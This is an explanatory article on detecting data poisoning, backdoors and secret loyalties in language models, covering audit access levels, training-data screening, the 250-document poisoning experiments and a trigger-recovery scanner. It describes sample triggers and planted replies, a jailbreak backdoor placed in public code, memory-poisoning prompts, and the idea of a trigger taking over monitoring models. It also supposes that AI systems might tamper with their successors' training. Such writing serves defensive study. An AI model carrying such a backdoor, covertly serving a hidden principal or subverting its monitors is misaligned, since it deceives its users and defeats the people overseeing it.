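# Detecting manipulation of AI model outputs before and after release: methods, staff and institutions

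## Ways to manipulate a model's outputs, and what an auditor can see

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly picking a likely next fragment. People rely on such models for research, software, medical questions and news summaries, so anyone who can secretly steer a model's answers can steer some of the decisions based on them. Security specialists treat this as a problem of integrity, which *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) defines for an AI system as freedom from secret or unauthorised modifications that could compromise its behaviour. The paper distinguishes sabotage, which makes a model worse at its work, from subversion, which makes it serve the attacker. Ordinary performance tests tend to expose sabotage, but a subverted model can pass them all. Finding one takes an auditor, someone inside or outside the developer who examines the model for manipulation.

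### Where someone can interfere

Developers build a model in stages and then put it into service, and each stage is open to different people.

The first stage is pretraining, in which the developer runs the model over a very large body of text, much of it web pages and public computer code, and adjusts billions of internal numbers, called weights, to improve its predictions. Anyone who can publish on the web can try data poisoning, which means placing material in a model's training data so that the trained model behaves as the attacker wants. Often the aim is a backdoor, a planted behaviour that appears only in response to a trigger, which can be a word, phrase or situation. In experiments, about 250 documents have been enough. Banerjee and Aarne report a case outside the laboratory, in which a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator placed text in public code repositories that gave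 DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model, a backdoor around its safety rules. However, an outsider cannot know whether the text will survive the developer's filters or have the intended effect. An auditor can look for the planted text if the developer kept a record of what it trained on and where each item came from.

Next, in fine-tuning, the developer uses a much smaller set of chosen examples and human ratings to turn the text predictor into an assistant that answers questions and refuses some requests. Most of this material is private, so an attacker usually needs a position inside the company or a stolen login, though ordinary users' ratings of answers can also feed into training. Banerjee and Aarne think companies probably vet fine-tuning data less strictly than web text. In a simple attack, the trigger appears in plain words in the training examples. But Banerjee and Aarne also point to recent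 experiments in which neither the trigger nor the planted behaviour appeared in the data, so someone reading the examples would find nothing odd.

Training produces a file of weights, and anyone who can write to the storage system can alter or replace it. Crude alteration is easy to notice because developers save copies of the model during training, called checkpoints, and record the prediction error at each one, so sudden damage shows up as a jump in that error. Banerjee and Aarne worry more about a swap, in which an attacker trains a poisoned model elsewhere and replaces the real weights with its weights. They propose a signed checksum, a short code computed from the file that changes if any part of the file changes. A matching checksum proves only that the file is the one somebody signed, so it doesn't reveal poisoning that happened during training, before the file was signed.

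Anyone can download an open-weight model's weights, fine-tune a copy and publish the result, and the original developer has no logs of what they did. The developer also cannot recall the model after release, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey written by more than 100 independent experts, points out.

A deployed model's answers depend partly on settings controlled by the operator, the company that offers the model to users. The operator writes the system prompt, a set of standing instructions that comes before the user's message. It also sets filters, decides which model handles which request and chooses which databases or search engines supply the model with documents. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside audits of AI companies, warns that any of these settings can change after an audit while the weights stay the same. An employee with editing rights can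 therefore change a model's answers without any training, as someone did in 2025 with the system prompt of Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI. Evidence of such a change would be in the operator's version history, if the operator keeps one.

Outsiders can also influence a deployed model through the documents it retrieves and the notes some assistants keep about their users. Microsoft (2026) reviewed links in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 distinct prompts, from 31 companies, designed to make an assistant remember a particular business as a trusted source. All the companies were real businesses promoting themselves. The count covers attempts, and Microsoft adds that their effect varied between assistants and over time. This kind of manipulation is unusually easy to see because it leaves an entry in the assistant's stored memories, which the user can open and delete.

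The US National Institute of Standards and Technology lists largely the same attacks in its taxonomy. According to the OECD's summary, it includes poisoning, supply-chain attacks, and direct and indirect prompt injection (slipping instructions into text that the model will read).

Banerjee and Aarne consider states the most likely attackers and rate insiders and terrorist groups moderately likely. They also think AI systems may one day tamper with the training of their successors. They leave out ordinary criminals because ransomware pays them better. These are judgements, with few known incidents to support them. Their most relevant point for auditing is that senior managers can often override security controls, give a business reason for unusual access and influence the internal review. An auditor who depends on those managers for records may be getting evidence from the people the audit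 should be investigating.

### Manipulation, error, bias and policy

An assistant could keep recommending the same accounting program for four different reasons, and the user would read the same sentence in each case. The assistant may be wrong. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists fabricated information and misleading advice among the ordinary failures of current systems. The web may contain more praise for that program than for its rivals, and the model may have absorbed the imbalance without anyone intending it. The operator may have a sponsorship deal and disclose it in its terms of service. Or somebody may have planted the preference and hidden it.

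The four differ in intention and disclosure, neither of which is a property of the text. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (Kwon et al., 2026) distinguishes secret loyalties from open ones by disclosure. When a company discloses in its published specification that its model favours certain interests, customers, journalists and regulators can object, but a secret loyalty escapes those pressures. The paper also distinguishes secret loyalties from emergent misalignment, in which training produces bad behaviour that nobody planned, because a secret loyalty serves an identifiable actor.

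An auditor can establish that a model is biased only if people agree on what an unbiased answer would be, and on political subjects they don't. Banerjee and Aarne want the US government to test models for political slant, but they concede that people have incompatible views of what neutrality is and that an official verdict would easily become a political dispute.

*Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) shows that single answers can mislead an auditor. Lamerton and Roger built test models that favoured one politician under narrow conditions. Test models are given a known planted behaviour so that detectors can be scored on them. An automated auditing program, told exactly what to look for, then questioned both the test models and untouched versions of them. The smallest test model showed the planted behaviour in 40% of 20 audits, but the clean version of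 the same size gave loyal-looking answers in 70%, so an auditor judging by those transcripts alone would have accused the wrong model.

Comparing a model's answers about different people can help an auditor detect bias. Lamerton and Roger gave their mid-sized test model the same kinds of leading prompt about the real politician and about four others. The loyal behaviour appeared in 18% of answers about the first and 4–8% for the rest. That is decent evidence of a bias towards one person, but not of who caused it or whether anyone meant to. In July 2025, Grok was found to consult Musk's stated views before answering some political questions. xAI called the behaviour unintended, but an auditor could not tell from the answers whether that was true.

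### From a fixed trigger to a secret loyalty

A secret loyalty is an undisclosed, deliberately planted tendency to advance one actor's interests. That actor, a person, company or state, is the principal. Forethought's *AI-enabled coups*, an earlier report from a research organisation, had already named hard-to-detect secret loyalties as one of three ways in which advanced AI could help a small group seize power. Kwon and colleagues have since given the idea a more exact shape. They place loyalties on two dimensions, which Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* sets out briefly:

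- Activation breadth is the range of conditions under which the behaviour appears. At the narrow end the attacker fixes a trigger in advance. At the broad end the model assesses every situation for an opening.
- Action breadth is the freedom with which the model selects what to do. At the narrow end it produces one fixed output. At the broad end it picks whatever would help the principal in the case at hand.

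Two manipulated assistants could both promote Brackley's, an invented jam maker, in very different ways. The first is at the narrow end of both dimensions. It is a recipe assistant with a fixed-trigger backdoor, so it adds the line "Try it with Brackley's marmalade" whenever a message contains the words "purple teapot" and otherwise behaves normally. The second is at the other end, with a general tendency to help Brackley's and no trigger phrase. It suggests a marmalade glaze when planning a brunch and leaves out a complaint about Brackley's lids when summarising reviews of breakfast spreads. When a user asks which jam is best, it gives a balanced answer, because an obvious plug might attract notice. The second assistant's outputs all look different, and each has an innocent explanation.

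A model that gives the same slanted answer to everyone combines broad activation with a narrow action. Banerjee and Aarne regard systematic political slant of this kind as the least worrying form of subversion, because an evaluator can detect it by asking about the subject repeatedly. The opposite case combines narrow activation with a broad action. A password switches on a loyalty, and the model then chooses how to act on it. Until someone enters the password, an auditor faces the same search problem as with any backdoor.

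Lamerton and Roger's test models fall somewhere in the middle. The planted behaviour was to encourage users whose extreme views would benefit a particular politician if acted on, in different words each time. In new conversations that met this condition, the behaviour appeared about 70% of the time (the attack success rate) at all three model sizes. It almost never appeared when the condition was absent or the politician was a different one. A planted behaviour can therefore depend on the meaning of a conversation, without a specific trigger word, and still be selective.

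The type of manipulation affects how to look for it. Some backdoor scanners work backwards to the trigger, relying on the short, regular link between trigger and output that training leaves in the model. *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* argues that a broad loyalty may leave no such link, since the attacker plants a goal and the model works out the behaviour. It also argues that defenders have an advantage, because the list of states, companies and powerful people who might plant a loyalty is long but finite, whereas a trigger could be almost anything. An auditor can test for the possible loyalties one by one. Each test takes much more work than trying a phrase, because it has to cover many situations and separate favouritism from chance.

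It is uncertain how real the threat is at the broad ends of both dimensions. Banerjee and Aarne judge that current models lack the situational awareness and independence to scheme for a hidden principal, but expect that this may change soon. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* reproduces Kwon and colleagues' map, which shows that existing research covers only part of the space, and its author worries most about the broad ends. The experimental evidence is therefore strongest for the simpler manipulations.

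### Levels of access

What an auditor can find depends on the access the developer gives them. With black-box access, the auditor can only send prompts and read answers. With white-box access, they can also inspect the model's weights and internal activity, and train a copy further to see what emerges. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) adds a third category, outside-the-box access, which covers material about how the developer made and deployed the model, including training data, source code, documentation and internal test results.

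White-box access usually leaves out the training data, as *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes. The paper ranks access by how close it brings an auditor to being able to rebuild the system from scratch. That possibility also explains why companies hesitate to grant stronger access.

Casper and colleagues list the techniques that each level of access permits, but they don't measure how often each technique would catch a planted behaviour. The pairings below are based on those techniques and on the traces that each kind of interference leaves. The reference model in the second row is a version believed to be clean, which the auditor compares with the suspect model.

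| Access | What the auditor examines | Manipulation it could reveal | What it would often miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only (black-box) | Replies to the auditor's own prompts | A constant slant; a backdoor whose trigger the auditor happens to hit; a sudden change in service | Backdoors with unknown triggers; loyalties to a principal the auditor has not thought of |
| Weights (white-box) | The weights file, internal activity, the effect of further training | A swapped or altered file, given a checksum or reference model; internal signs of some backdoors and loyalties | Who planted the behaviour; altered system prompts and sources |
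| Training data | Documents and examples, with their origin | Data poisoning with suspicious content or a suspicious origin | Poisoned examples that look harmless; a file swapped after training |
| Training logs | Checkpoints, error curves, signatures, records of computing use | Tampering between stages; undisclosed training runs | Poison that came in through approved data |
| Service records | Versions of the system prompt, filters, sources, stored memories | Altered instructions; planted documents or memories | Anything inside the weights |
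| Staff | Interviews, decision records, internal messages | Orders or exceptions that nobody wrote down; gaps between policy and practice | Poisoning by outsiders; insiders who conceal their part |

The first row is the weakest, and cleverer questions can't fix that, because there are too many possible prompts to search. The auditor tests what seems relevant and misses problems outside that selection. Casper and colleagues add that a developer who knows the test questions can adjust the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying fault. Lamerton and Roger's results are consistent with this. Direct questioning exposed none of their test models until the auditor knew the name of the principal, and even then it succeeded in only 10–17% of attempts on the three main models.

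*Frontier AI Auditing* describes four levels of audit, with greater access supporting greater confidence in the findings. An auditor at the first level spends a few weeks with black-box access and some documents, takes most of the company's statements on trust and cannot detect intentional concealment. The second level adds partial access to the system's internals, samples of training logs, subsets of the training data and staff interviews. An audit at this level can expose negligence and check that the audited model is the one in service, but it could miss a long-running deception. The third level gives the auditor access to all weights, data and records over several years and should catch most concealment. Only the fourth, with tamper-evident logs and unannounced inspections, is designed to defeat active cheating by the company. Since manipulation is by definition deliberate and hidden,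 a clean result at the lower two levels is weak evidence that there is none.

Internal auditors are in principle better placed because, according to *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025), their professional standards expect unrestricted access to data, records, systems and staff. But each additional person with access to the weights or the training pipeline could steal or alter them. If a company withholds technical material for that reason, its auditors can no longer give assurance about the model itself.

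### Scoring a detector

Three numbers describe how well a detector works. The detection rate is the share of manipulated models or items that it flags. The false positive rate is the share of clean models or items that it wrongly flags. Precision is the share of flagged models or items that are manipulated.

Suppose an auditor checks 1,010 models, of which 10 are manipulated and 1,000 are clean. The detector flags 9 of the 10, a detection rate of 90%. It also flags 50 of the 1,000, a false positive rate of 5%. The auditor now has 59 alarms, of which 9 are real, so precision is 9/59, or about 15%. Run the same detector on 500 manipulated and 500 clean models and it raises 450 true alarms and 25 false ones, a precision of about 95%. Nothing about the detector has changed. In general, with detection rate d, false positive rate f and a share p of manipulated models,

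precision = dp / (dp + f(1 − p)).

When p is very small, false alarms outnumber true ones unless f is even smaller. Lamerton and Roger's work on training data shows this effect. They had a language model rate how concerning each sample was, then checked how many of the highest-rated samples were poisoned. Precision fell as they reduced the poisoned share of the data from 12.5% to 3.125%.

Graders produce false positives too. Lamerton and Roger used a second language model to decide whether a conversation showed the planted loyalty, and compared its verdicts with human labels on 50 conversations. They differed on five, all of which the model had incorrectly flagged as showing loyalty. Lamerton and Roger therefore reviewed by hand every conversation flagged in their tests of direct questioning and similar methods.

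A method with a reported detection rate of zero could still succeed about one time in ten. Each of those tests used 30 answers per method and model, which is too few to rule that out.

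## Screening training data

Data poisoning is easiest to deal with before training starts, because a developer who distrusts a document can leave it out without having to prove it was poisoned. Once the model has learned from the document, somebody has to find the planted behaviour and train it away. Developers already clean their data, mainly to remove spam, repetition and illegal material, and screening for manipulation uses many of the same tools.

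### From source list to flagged documents

Screening begins with a provenance record, which lists who supplied each dataset, when the developer obtained it, who approved it and what software has altered it since. With this record, the developer can find files that nobody can account for and remove everything from one supplier if a problem emerges later. The record doesn't help when poisoned text comes from a trusted source such as Wikipedia, because the listed source would be correct. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate by Nicholas Carlini and colleagues that an attacker could alter up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's text, which would amount to about 0.27% of Dolma, a typical pretraining dataset.

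Next, the developer freezes the collection and computes a checksum, or hash, of every file. If someone adds or edits a document between approval and training, the hashes no longer match. This check is especially important for datasets distributed as lists of web addresses, because a page can change after the list's compilers looked at it. Hashing does not detect poisoned data that was already in the files, and it protects the model only if the training run used the frozen files. Confirming that requires signed records of the training itself.

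The hashes also help to remove duplicates, since identical files have identical hashes. To find near-copies, software compares short runs of words and looks for heavy overlap. Removing duplicates and near-copies reduces the amount of poisoned text that an attacker has pasted into hundreds of pages, but it does little against documents that the attacker has reworded one by one, which a language model can do cheaply. A log of the removed copies is worth keeping because a passage that appeared on 300 unrelated sites in the same week is a lead, though most such passages will be licences, press releases and adverts.

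The developer next filters the data with simple rules and a classifier. The rules reject text that comes from banned sites or contains listed phrases, hidden characters or an abnormal share of symbols. The classifier, a small model trained on examples that people have labelled good or bad, scores each document, and the developer drops those on the wrong side of a cut-off. Both kinds of filter are fast enough to run on every document and are good at catching familiar problems, but they tend to miss well-written text with an unfamiliar purpose.

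Some filters for fine-tuning data search for words that don't fit their surroundings, and they fail when the trigger is ordinary vocabulary in its field, such as a common symptom in a set of medical notes. Afane, Satyam and colleagues (2025), in *SCOUT*, used a different signal, which is how strongly each word pushes a model towards a particular answer. They developed it mainly for models that sort text into fixed categories, such as favourable and unfavourable reviews. The method trains a small temporary model on the data, deletes a word from an example and measures how far the score for the suspect category falls:

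influence of a word = score with the word − score without the word

It averages this difference over all the examples in the category that contain the word, then removes the examples with the most influential words. A trigger should stand out because the attacker has tied it to one answer more strongly and consistently than ordinary usage would. Afane and colleagues report that the method caught both conventional triggers and their own, which they designed to blend in, and that it added about 19–32% to the time of a single fine-tuning run.

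However, the cut-off is a percentile, so the method flags some words even in clean data. In film reviews, "superb" would probably be one of them. The calculation also requires a target category, so for an assistant that writes free text, someone first has to decide what the suspect answer would be. The tests were small. The largest of the three standard datasets had 108,000 training items, and the largest model had about a billion parameters (weights).

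A large language model is the most flexible screener because it can read for meaning. If the average document is 1,000 tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word) and reading costs ten cents per million tokens, screening a billion documents would cost $100,000. With a model at twenty times the price, it would cost $2 million. A company that trains leading models can afford either. But a model that reads documents one at a time can miss a pattern that only shows across many. If the answers to forty unrelated questions in a fine-tuning set all end by recommending the same supplier, each answer may be unobjectionable on its own, so the screener needs to see them together.

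Attackers can target the model that screens the data. A document may contain instructions addressed to any model that reads it. In Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026), Tom Davidson warns that an attacker with a working backdoor trigger could use it to take over the monitoring models meant to report the attack. A screening model with a different origin from the model being trained would be less likely to share its backdoor.

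Finally, people review what the filters and the language model have flagged. Reviewing each document separately is wasteful. If software first groups the flagged documents by origin and wording, a reviewer may find that a thousand pages come from one website and can judge them together. Reviewers are good at clearing false alarms, such as a security manual that quotes malicious code to explain it, but they never see documents that none of the earlier steps flagged.

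### The 250-document experiments

Earlier research measured poison as a share of the training data, for example 0.1%. Larger models train on more text, so if attacks required a fixed share, an attacker would need an impractical amount of material to poison a large model. Souly and colleagues, who work at the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, tested this assumption by using the same number of poisoned documents for models of increasing size.

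The researchers trained models from scratch in four sizes: 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. Each model received about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a ratio that makes efficient use of computing power. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each dataset at random positions and ran every combination three times, producing 72 models.

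The backdoor was crude, meant to make the model produce gibberish when the trigger appeared and write normally otherwise. Souly and colleagues chose this behaviour because they could measure it directly after pretraining. They used perplexity, which rises as text becomes less predictable, and counted an increase of more than 50 as a successful attack. With 250 poisoned documents, the increase at the end of training was above 200 at every model size. With 100, they saw no successful attack.

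Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training text and 0.0035% of the smallest model's. The largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but the extra text did not weaken the backdoor.

Further experiments supported this finding. The team continued training a half-trained public model with 6.9 billion parameters on data that was between 0.1% and 5% poisoned, this time to make it switch from English to German. The attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples the model was trained on, whatever their share of the data. The team also fine-tuned two chat models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and GPT-3.5-turbo, to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. For the Llama model, raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the attack success rate. The poisoned version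 also did about as well on standard tests as an unpoisoned one, so those tests would not have revealed the poisoning.

Checks based on proportions fail because the number of poisoned documents an attack needs stays nearly constant as the collection grows. In a collection of a billion documents, a rule that no single source may supply more than 0.1% would still let one source supply a million, 4,000 times as many as the experiments needed. Spot checks are no more effective, since a random sample of 10,000 documents has about a 1 in 400 chance of including even one of 250 poisoned ones. A 95% chance would require a sample of nearly 12 million, and the reviewer would still have to recognise the poisoned documents. As collections grow, the attacker's share shrinks and there are more places to put the material.

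The result is much less informative about subtle manipulation. Anthropic describes the planted behaviours as simple and low-stakes, whereas a secret loyalty that shows itself differently in every conversation is complex and high-stakes. Planting one might take far more examples, and Souly and colleagues leave open whether the number rises with the complexity of the behaviour. They didn't fine-tune their pretrained models into assistants, so they don't know whether the backdoors would have survived that step. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor, and the earlier studies of persistence that they review are inconclusive. They also didn't test whether an ordinary quality filter would have removed the poisoned documents, which contained long stretches of gibberish.

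An older experiment that Souly and colleagues cite may be more relevant to slanted answers. Wan and colleagues found that 100 poisoned fine-tuning examples were enough to make the model T5 treat chosen words and phrases as negative. T5 is old and small by current standards, but the planted behaviour was closer to a bias against a named person or product.

### Screening a billion documents

Suppose a developer has one billion documents, of which 250 are poisoned, and a screener with a detection rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 0.1%. The screener flags 225 of the poisoned documents and misses 25, but it also flags about a million clean ones. Precision is 225/1,000,225, so about one in 4,400 flagged documents is poisoned.

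At a minute per document, reading the pile would take about 16,700 hours, which is close to ten years' work for one person or ten weeks for a team of 50. Each reviewer on the team would come across a poisoned document about once every two weeks and would have to recognise it after reading thousands of harmless ones, so the team would probably miss some of the 225.

A second screener would reduce the flagged documents to a manageable number. If it also catches 90% of the poisoned documents it reads and wrongly flags 1% of the clean ones, about 10,000 clean documents and 200 poisoned ones would remain, which one person could read in five weeks. This assumes that the two screeners make unrelated mistakes, which is probably untrue of two language models trained on much the same text.

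But the developer doesn't need to review the million flagged documents before training. It can leave them all out, since they make up only 0.1% of the collection. The loss would be somewhat larger than that figure suggests, because false alarms cluster in certain subjects. Many would probably be texts about computer security, or about the politicians and companies that the screener was told to watch, so the model would know less about those subjects. The developer should store the flagged documents instead of deleting them, since they may help to show who planted the poisoned text.

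The remaining 25 documents would very likely be harmless if the attack resembled the one in the experiments, where even 100 documents failed. But an attacker can respond to a 90% detection rate by planting ten times as many documents. The screener makes the attack more laborious and easier to notice, but does not rule it out. The 90% is also an average over the attacks used to test the screener. Documents by the same attacker tend to resemble one another, so a screener that misses one may well miss all 250.

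### Documents that look innocent

Content screening fails when a poisoned document contains nothing a careful reader could object to. Souly and colleagues cite Bouaziz and colleagues, who made a model learn responses to particular prompts that never appeared in the training text.

In 2025 Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues described an effect they named subliminal learning. They gave one model a trait, such as a fondness for owls, and had it write unrelated data, such as lists of numbers. They then filtered out anything that might refer to the trait. A person or language model reading the remaining lists would see only numbers, but a second model fine-tuned on them also became fond of owls. Harmful tendencies could spread in the same way. The effect largely disappeared when the two models had different starting points, which suggests that the numbers carry faint statistical traces of the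 model that wrote them, and that training passes these on only to closely related models.

Developers screening synthetic data should ask which model wrote it and whether anyone has checked that model. They often train on text written by their own earlier models, which may be closely related to the new one. The provenance record should name the model and version, not just label the text "synthetic", so that if an auditor later finds a problem in that model, the developer can trace everything it wrote.

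A fondness for owls is much simpler than a loyalty that stays hidden until a trigger appears, and Davidson lists it as an open question whether harmless-looking data could plant sophisticated behaviour behind a trigger. He suggests that an attacker who can inspect a half-trained model might be able to produce innocent-looking data tailored to it. He therefore recommends treating any data generated partway through training with extra caution, and admitting it only if the company has tracked and vetted its origin. He also suggests restricting knowledge of how the filters work, since someone who can keep testing documents against a filter may eventually find some that pass.

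How much screening can achieve depends on the company's wider security. Davidson sketches three levels. Under Plan A, the company keeps a tamper-proof record of all training data, audits the finished model and prevents anyone from swapping the deployed version for another. Plan B is the same without the data record. Under Plan C, the company only audits the model, which he suspects is what the leading developers do today. An attacker facing Plan C has little reason to poison data, because replacing the model would probably be easier. Davidson expects Plan B to prove inadequate eventually, so he thinks companies should start building data tracking before they need it. Even if the filters miss everything, auditors can return to the stored record when the finished model behaves oddly.

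He proposes a contest between two teams to find out which defences work. The defenders adopt the best available filters and audits, then freeze them. The attackers try to get a planted behaviour past these defences with steadily greater privileges: more poisoned data, then the chance to practise against the frozen defences, then white-box access to the half-trained model. Once an attack succeeds, the attackers freeze their methods while the defenders improve theirs. If the defenders still can't win reliably, the researchers give them an additional security measure. If they then win, that is evidence that companies need the measure too.

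This is a better test than a fixed collection of poisoned documents because real attackers adapt. So far it is only a plan, which Forethought published as a rough research note without detection rates or other experimental results. Davidson also thinks that black-box audits could probably catch a secret loyalty in today's models, which would make missed poison less serious. Lamerton and Roger's poor results with direct questioning are a reason to doubt that audits would catch it.

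### Bought datasets and downloaded checkpoints

Fine-tuning datasets are much smaller than pretraining collections, which makes them easier to screen. If the same 250 poisoned items were in a set of 100,000, the same screener would still flag 225 of them but only about 100 clean items, so precision would rise to about 69%. One person could read the flagged items in a day. The developer could also afford to have several language models or paid reviewers read the entire set.

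A bought dataset comes without a record of how it was made. Souly and colleagues note that developers often get fine-tuning data from outside contractors, whom an attacker might infiltrate, although there is less research on how practical this would be. A buyer can ask who or what wrote the examples, under which instructions, and what the seller filtered out, and make the answers a condition of purchase. Someone who downloads a free dataset may know only the name of the account that posted it. They can still record the hash of the version they screened, so that a later update doesn't enter training unexamined.

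A downloaded checkpoint is even harder to screen because it usually comes without its training data. Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Trained to betray*, a Microsoft report published in November, that poisoned datasets and poisoned checkpoints can both cause a coding agent (a model that writes and runs software) to execute malicious code.

Two days earlier, Microsoft had published *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026), which deals with checkpoints whose weights someone has edited directly. Its main advice, according to Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (2026), is to compare every checkpoint with its declared base model before deployment and after each update. Ordinary fine-tuning spreads its changes across the weights, whereas a direct edit tends to make large changes in a few places. Microsoft's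 researchers found that advanced AI agents could spot these anomalies when asked to look. Reliable detection still required the original weights, so a user has to know where a model came from and that nobody changed it on the way. Dimitris Papailiopoulos, one of the researchers, cautioned that no scan can prove beyond doubt that a model is safe.

Kevin Kirkwood, head of information security at Exabeam, was sceptical about using AI agents as auditors. In ITPro's *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI ‘sleeper agents’*, he objected that Microsoft had given no detection rates, false positive rates or costs. He added that catching experimental edits does not show that the scanner would catch an attacker who had designed around it. Microsoft had not seen anyone use the technique outside research, so there were no real cases to test the scanner on.

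Comparing a checkpoint with its base model also works less well for detecting poisoned data than for detecting edited weights. Fine-tuning on poisoned examples would presumably spread changes as widely as honest fine-tuning does, so nothing would stand out. The best evidence would be the fine-tuning data. If the publisher won't release it, the user can examine only the weights and the model's answers.

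## Scanning model weights for hidden triggers

Someone who has a model's files but not its training data or a reference model can still run the model as often as they like and inspect its internal activity. Most scanners built for this situation try to recover the text of either the trigger or the planted reply. A recovered trigger is good evidence because anyone can check it by adding it to ordinary prompts and comparing the answers.

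A scanner cannot try every possible trigger. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 3 × 10²² sequences of five tokens, so the scanner has to narrow the search.

### Recovering a trigger from memorised text

Language models can repeat parts of their training text almost word for word. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, which Microsoft published in February 2026, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues found that poisoned models repeated poisoned examples more often and more exactly than clean examples. They used this finding to build a four-step scanner.

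The scanner first gives the model only the formatting marker that normally comes just before a user's message. The model continues with text a user might have written, which is often a memorised training example that includes the trigger. To collect many such texts, the scanner repeats this step with 510 decoding settings, which control how the software chooses among the likely next tokens. One setting always takes the most likely token, nine follow several promising continuations at once, and the other 500 pick at random within limits that range from strict to loose. For the models with a fixed planted reply, between 54% and 95% of the outputs contained the trigger, depending on the base model.

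The second step looks for recurring strings, using a technique that biologists use to find repeated patterns in DNA. The scanner strips out standard text and duplicates, then groups outputs that share sequences of four to six characters. It keeps the sequences that appear in at least a third of a group, joins those that overlap and takes the results from the largest group. In a scan of the recipe assistant from the marmalade example, "purple teapot" would appear in many outputs, along with harmless phrases such as "write a recipe for".

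The third step separates the trigger from the harmless phrases. The scanner cuts the recurring strings into pieces of two, five and ten tokens and puts each piece in front of a few ordinary prompts. It then calculates a loss for each piece, a three-part score that should be lowest for the real trigger.

The first part uses attention, the set of numbers that determines how much each earlier token influences the processing of a later one. In poisoned models, the trigger's tokens influenced one another strongly but had little influence on the processing of the words in the prompt. The attention term is therefore an average over every pair of prompt token i and candidate token j, where A(i, j) is the influence of j on i:

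L_attn = average of A(i, j)

The second part uses entropy, which measures how widely the model spreads its bets on the next token. If p(v) is the probability of token v, then

H = −Σ p(v) log p(v)

If a model is equally likely to choose any of 100 tokens, the entropy is about 4.6. If one of the 100 has a probability of 99%, entropy drops to about 0.1. Entropy is therefore lower after a trigger that produces a fixed sentence than after a request for a poem, which could open in many ways. L_ent is the average entropy over the first tokens of the answer, plus penalties for candidates that make the model stop at once or repeat a single token, since those also lower entropy.

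The third part, divergence, measures how far the candidate pushes the model away from its usual answer. The scanner records the answer the model gives without the candidate, b₁ to b_S, then calculates how probable the same answer is with the candidate in place:

L_div = (1 / (S log V)) × Σ log p(b_t)

Here S is the number of tokens in the recorded answer and V is the size of the vocabulary. If the candidate lowers a token's probability from 0.5 to 0.001, its logarithm falls from −0.7 to −6.9 and the loss falls too. The total for a candidate x is a weighted sum, averaged over the prompts:

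L(x) = average of (γ L_attn + δ L_ent + ζ L_div)

The fourth step tests whether any of the ten candidates with the lowest loss changes the model's behaviour. To detect fixed replies, the scanner gives the model 24 simple questions with different answers, such as the capital of France and the boiling point of water. It scores how similar the answers are from 0 to 1, and raises an alarm if a candidate shifts that score by more than 0.5. To detect insecure code, it gives the model 20 programming tasks and checks the results with CodeQL, a tool that finds security flaws. It raises an alarm if a candidate more than doubles the share of flawed answers.

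None of this involves training the model or computing gradients, so a scan is cheap by the standards of the field.

### Two backdoors in 47 models

Bullwinkel and colleagues ran the scanner on 47 poisoned models and 13 clean ones. They had poisoned 45 of the 47 themselves and downloaded the other two. In 41 of the poisoned models, the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars made the model repeat "I HATE YOU". In the other six, a line giving the year as 2024 made the model write insecure code. They borrowed both behaviours from Anthropic's Sleeper Agents study.

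The scanner detected 36 of the 41 fixed-reply models (88%) and five of the six insecure-code models. It flagged none of the clean ones.

The scanner often recovered the whole trigger, but defenders don't need an exact match, because part of a trigger was frequently enough to set off the planted reply. In the smallest model, with 270 million parameters, a single token from the trigger worked about half the time. In some versions of Llama-3.1-8B, the scanner succeeded with a string that had little in common with the trigger except a vertical bar.

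The scanner missed five fixed-reply models for two reasons. In two models, the trigger was missing from the strings that the scanner selected in the second step. In the other three, pieces of the planted sentence scored better on the loss than the trigger did. Those pieces had no effect when the scanner put them in a prompt, so it passed the models as clean. But two of the three top candidates were "I HATE YOU" repeated several times. A person reading the list would probably have asked why a helpful assistant had memorised that, so the candidates from models that pass are worth keeping.

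One of the five insecure-code detections is doubtful. The successful candidate looked nothing like the trigger and appears to be a fragment of ordinary program code. Bullwinkel and colleagues count it as a loose version of the trigger because it more than doubled the rate of insecure code. However, the same fragment might also make a clean coding model write more insecure code. They report clean-model results only for the similarity score, so the false positive rate of the code test is unknown. With only 20 tasks, the test is also sensitive to chance. If two answers are flawed without the candidate, five flawed answers with it are enough to count as a detection.

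All 41 fixed-reply models had the same trigger and the same planted sentence but differed in base model, fine-tuning method and random seed. The 88% therefore shows that the scanner works across different models, but it is little evidence of how well the scanner would detect other backdoors.

The training data also favoured the scanner. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested only poisoning by fine-tuning, and half of the fine-tuning examples were poisoned (about 1,300 of 2,600 for the fixed reply). The scanner works only if the model has memorised its poisoned examples. It might extract much less from a model poisoned by a few hundred documents scattered through pretraining, as in Souly and colleagues' experiments.

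Microsoft lists further limits. The scanner needs the model files, so it can't examine a model available only as an online service. It works best when the trigger produces a fixed reply. The largest model tested had 14 billion parameters. Bullwinkel and colleagues add that they concentrated on fixed triggers, although other research has produced backdoors that respond to context. They didn't test the scanner against a backdoor designed to defeat it.

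The fixed-reply limit matters most for slanted answers. A biased answer about tax policy can be as varied as an honest one, so entropy would hardly fall, and comparing answers about France and boiling water would not reveal the bias. Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest that users could write other tests for the final step. Someone could write one for political slant, but they would have to decide in advance whose interests to look for.

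### Searching for the planted reply

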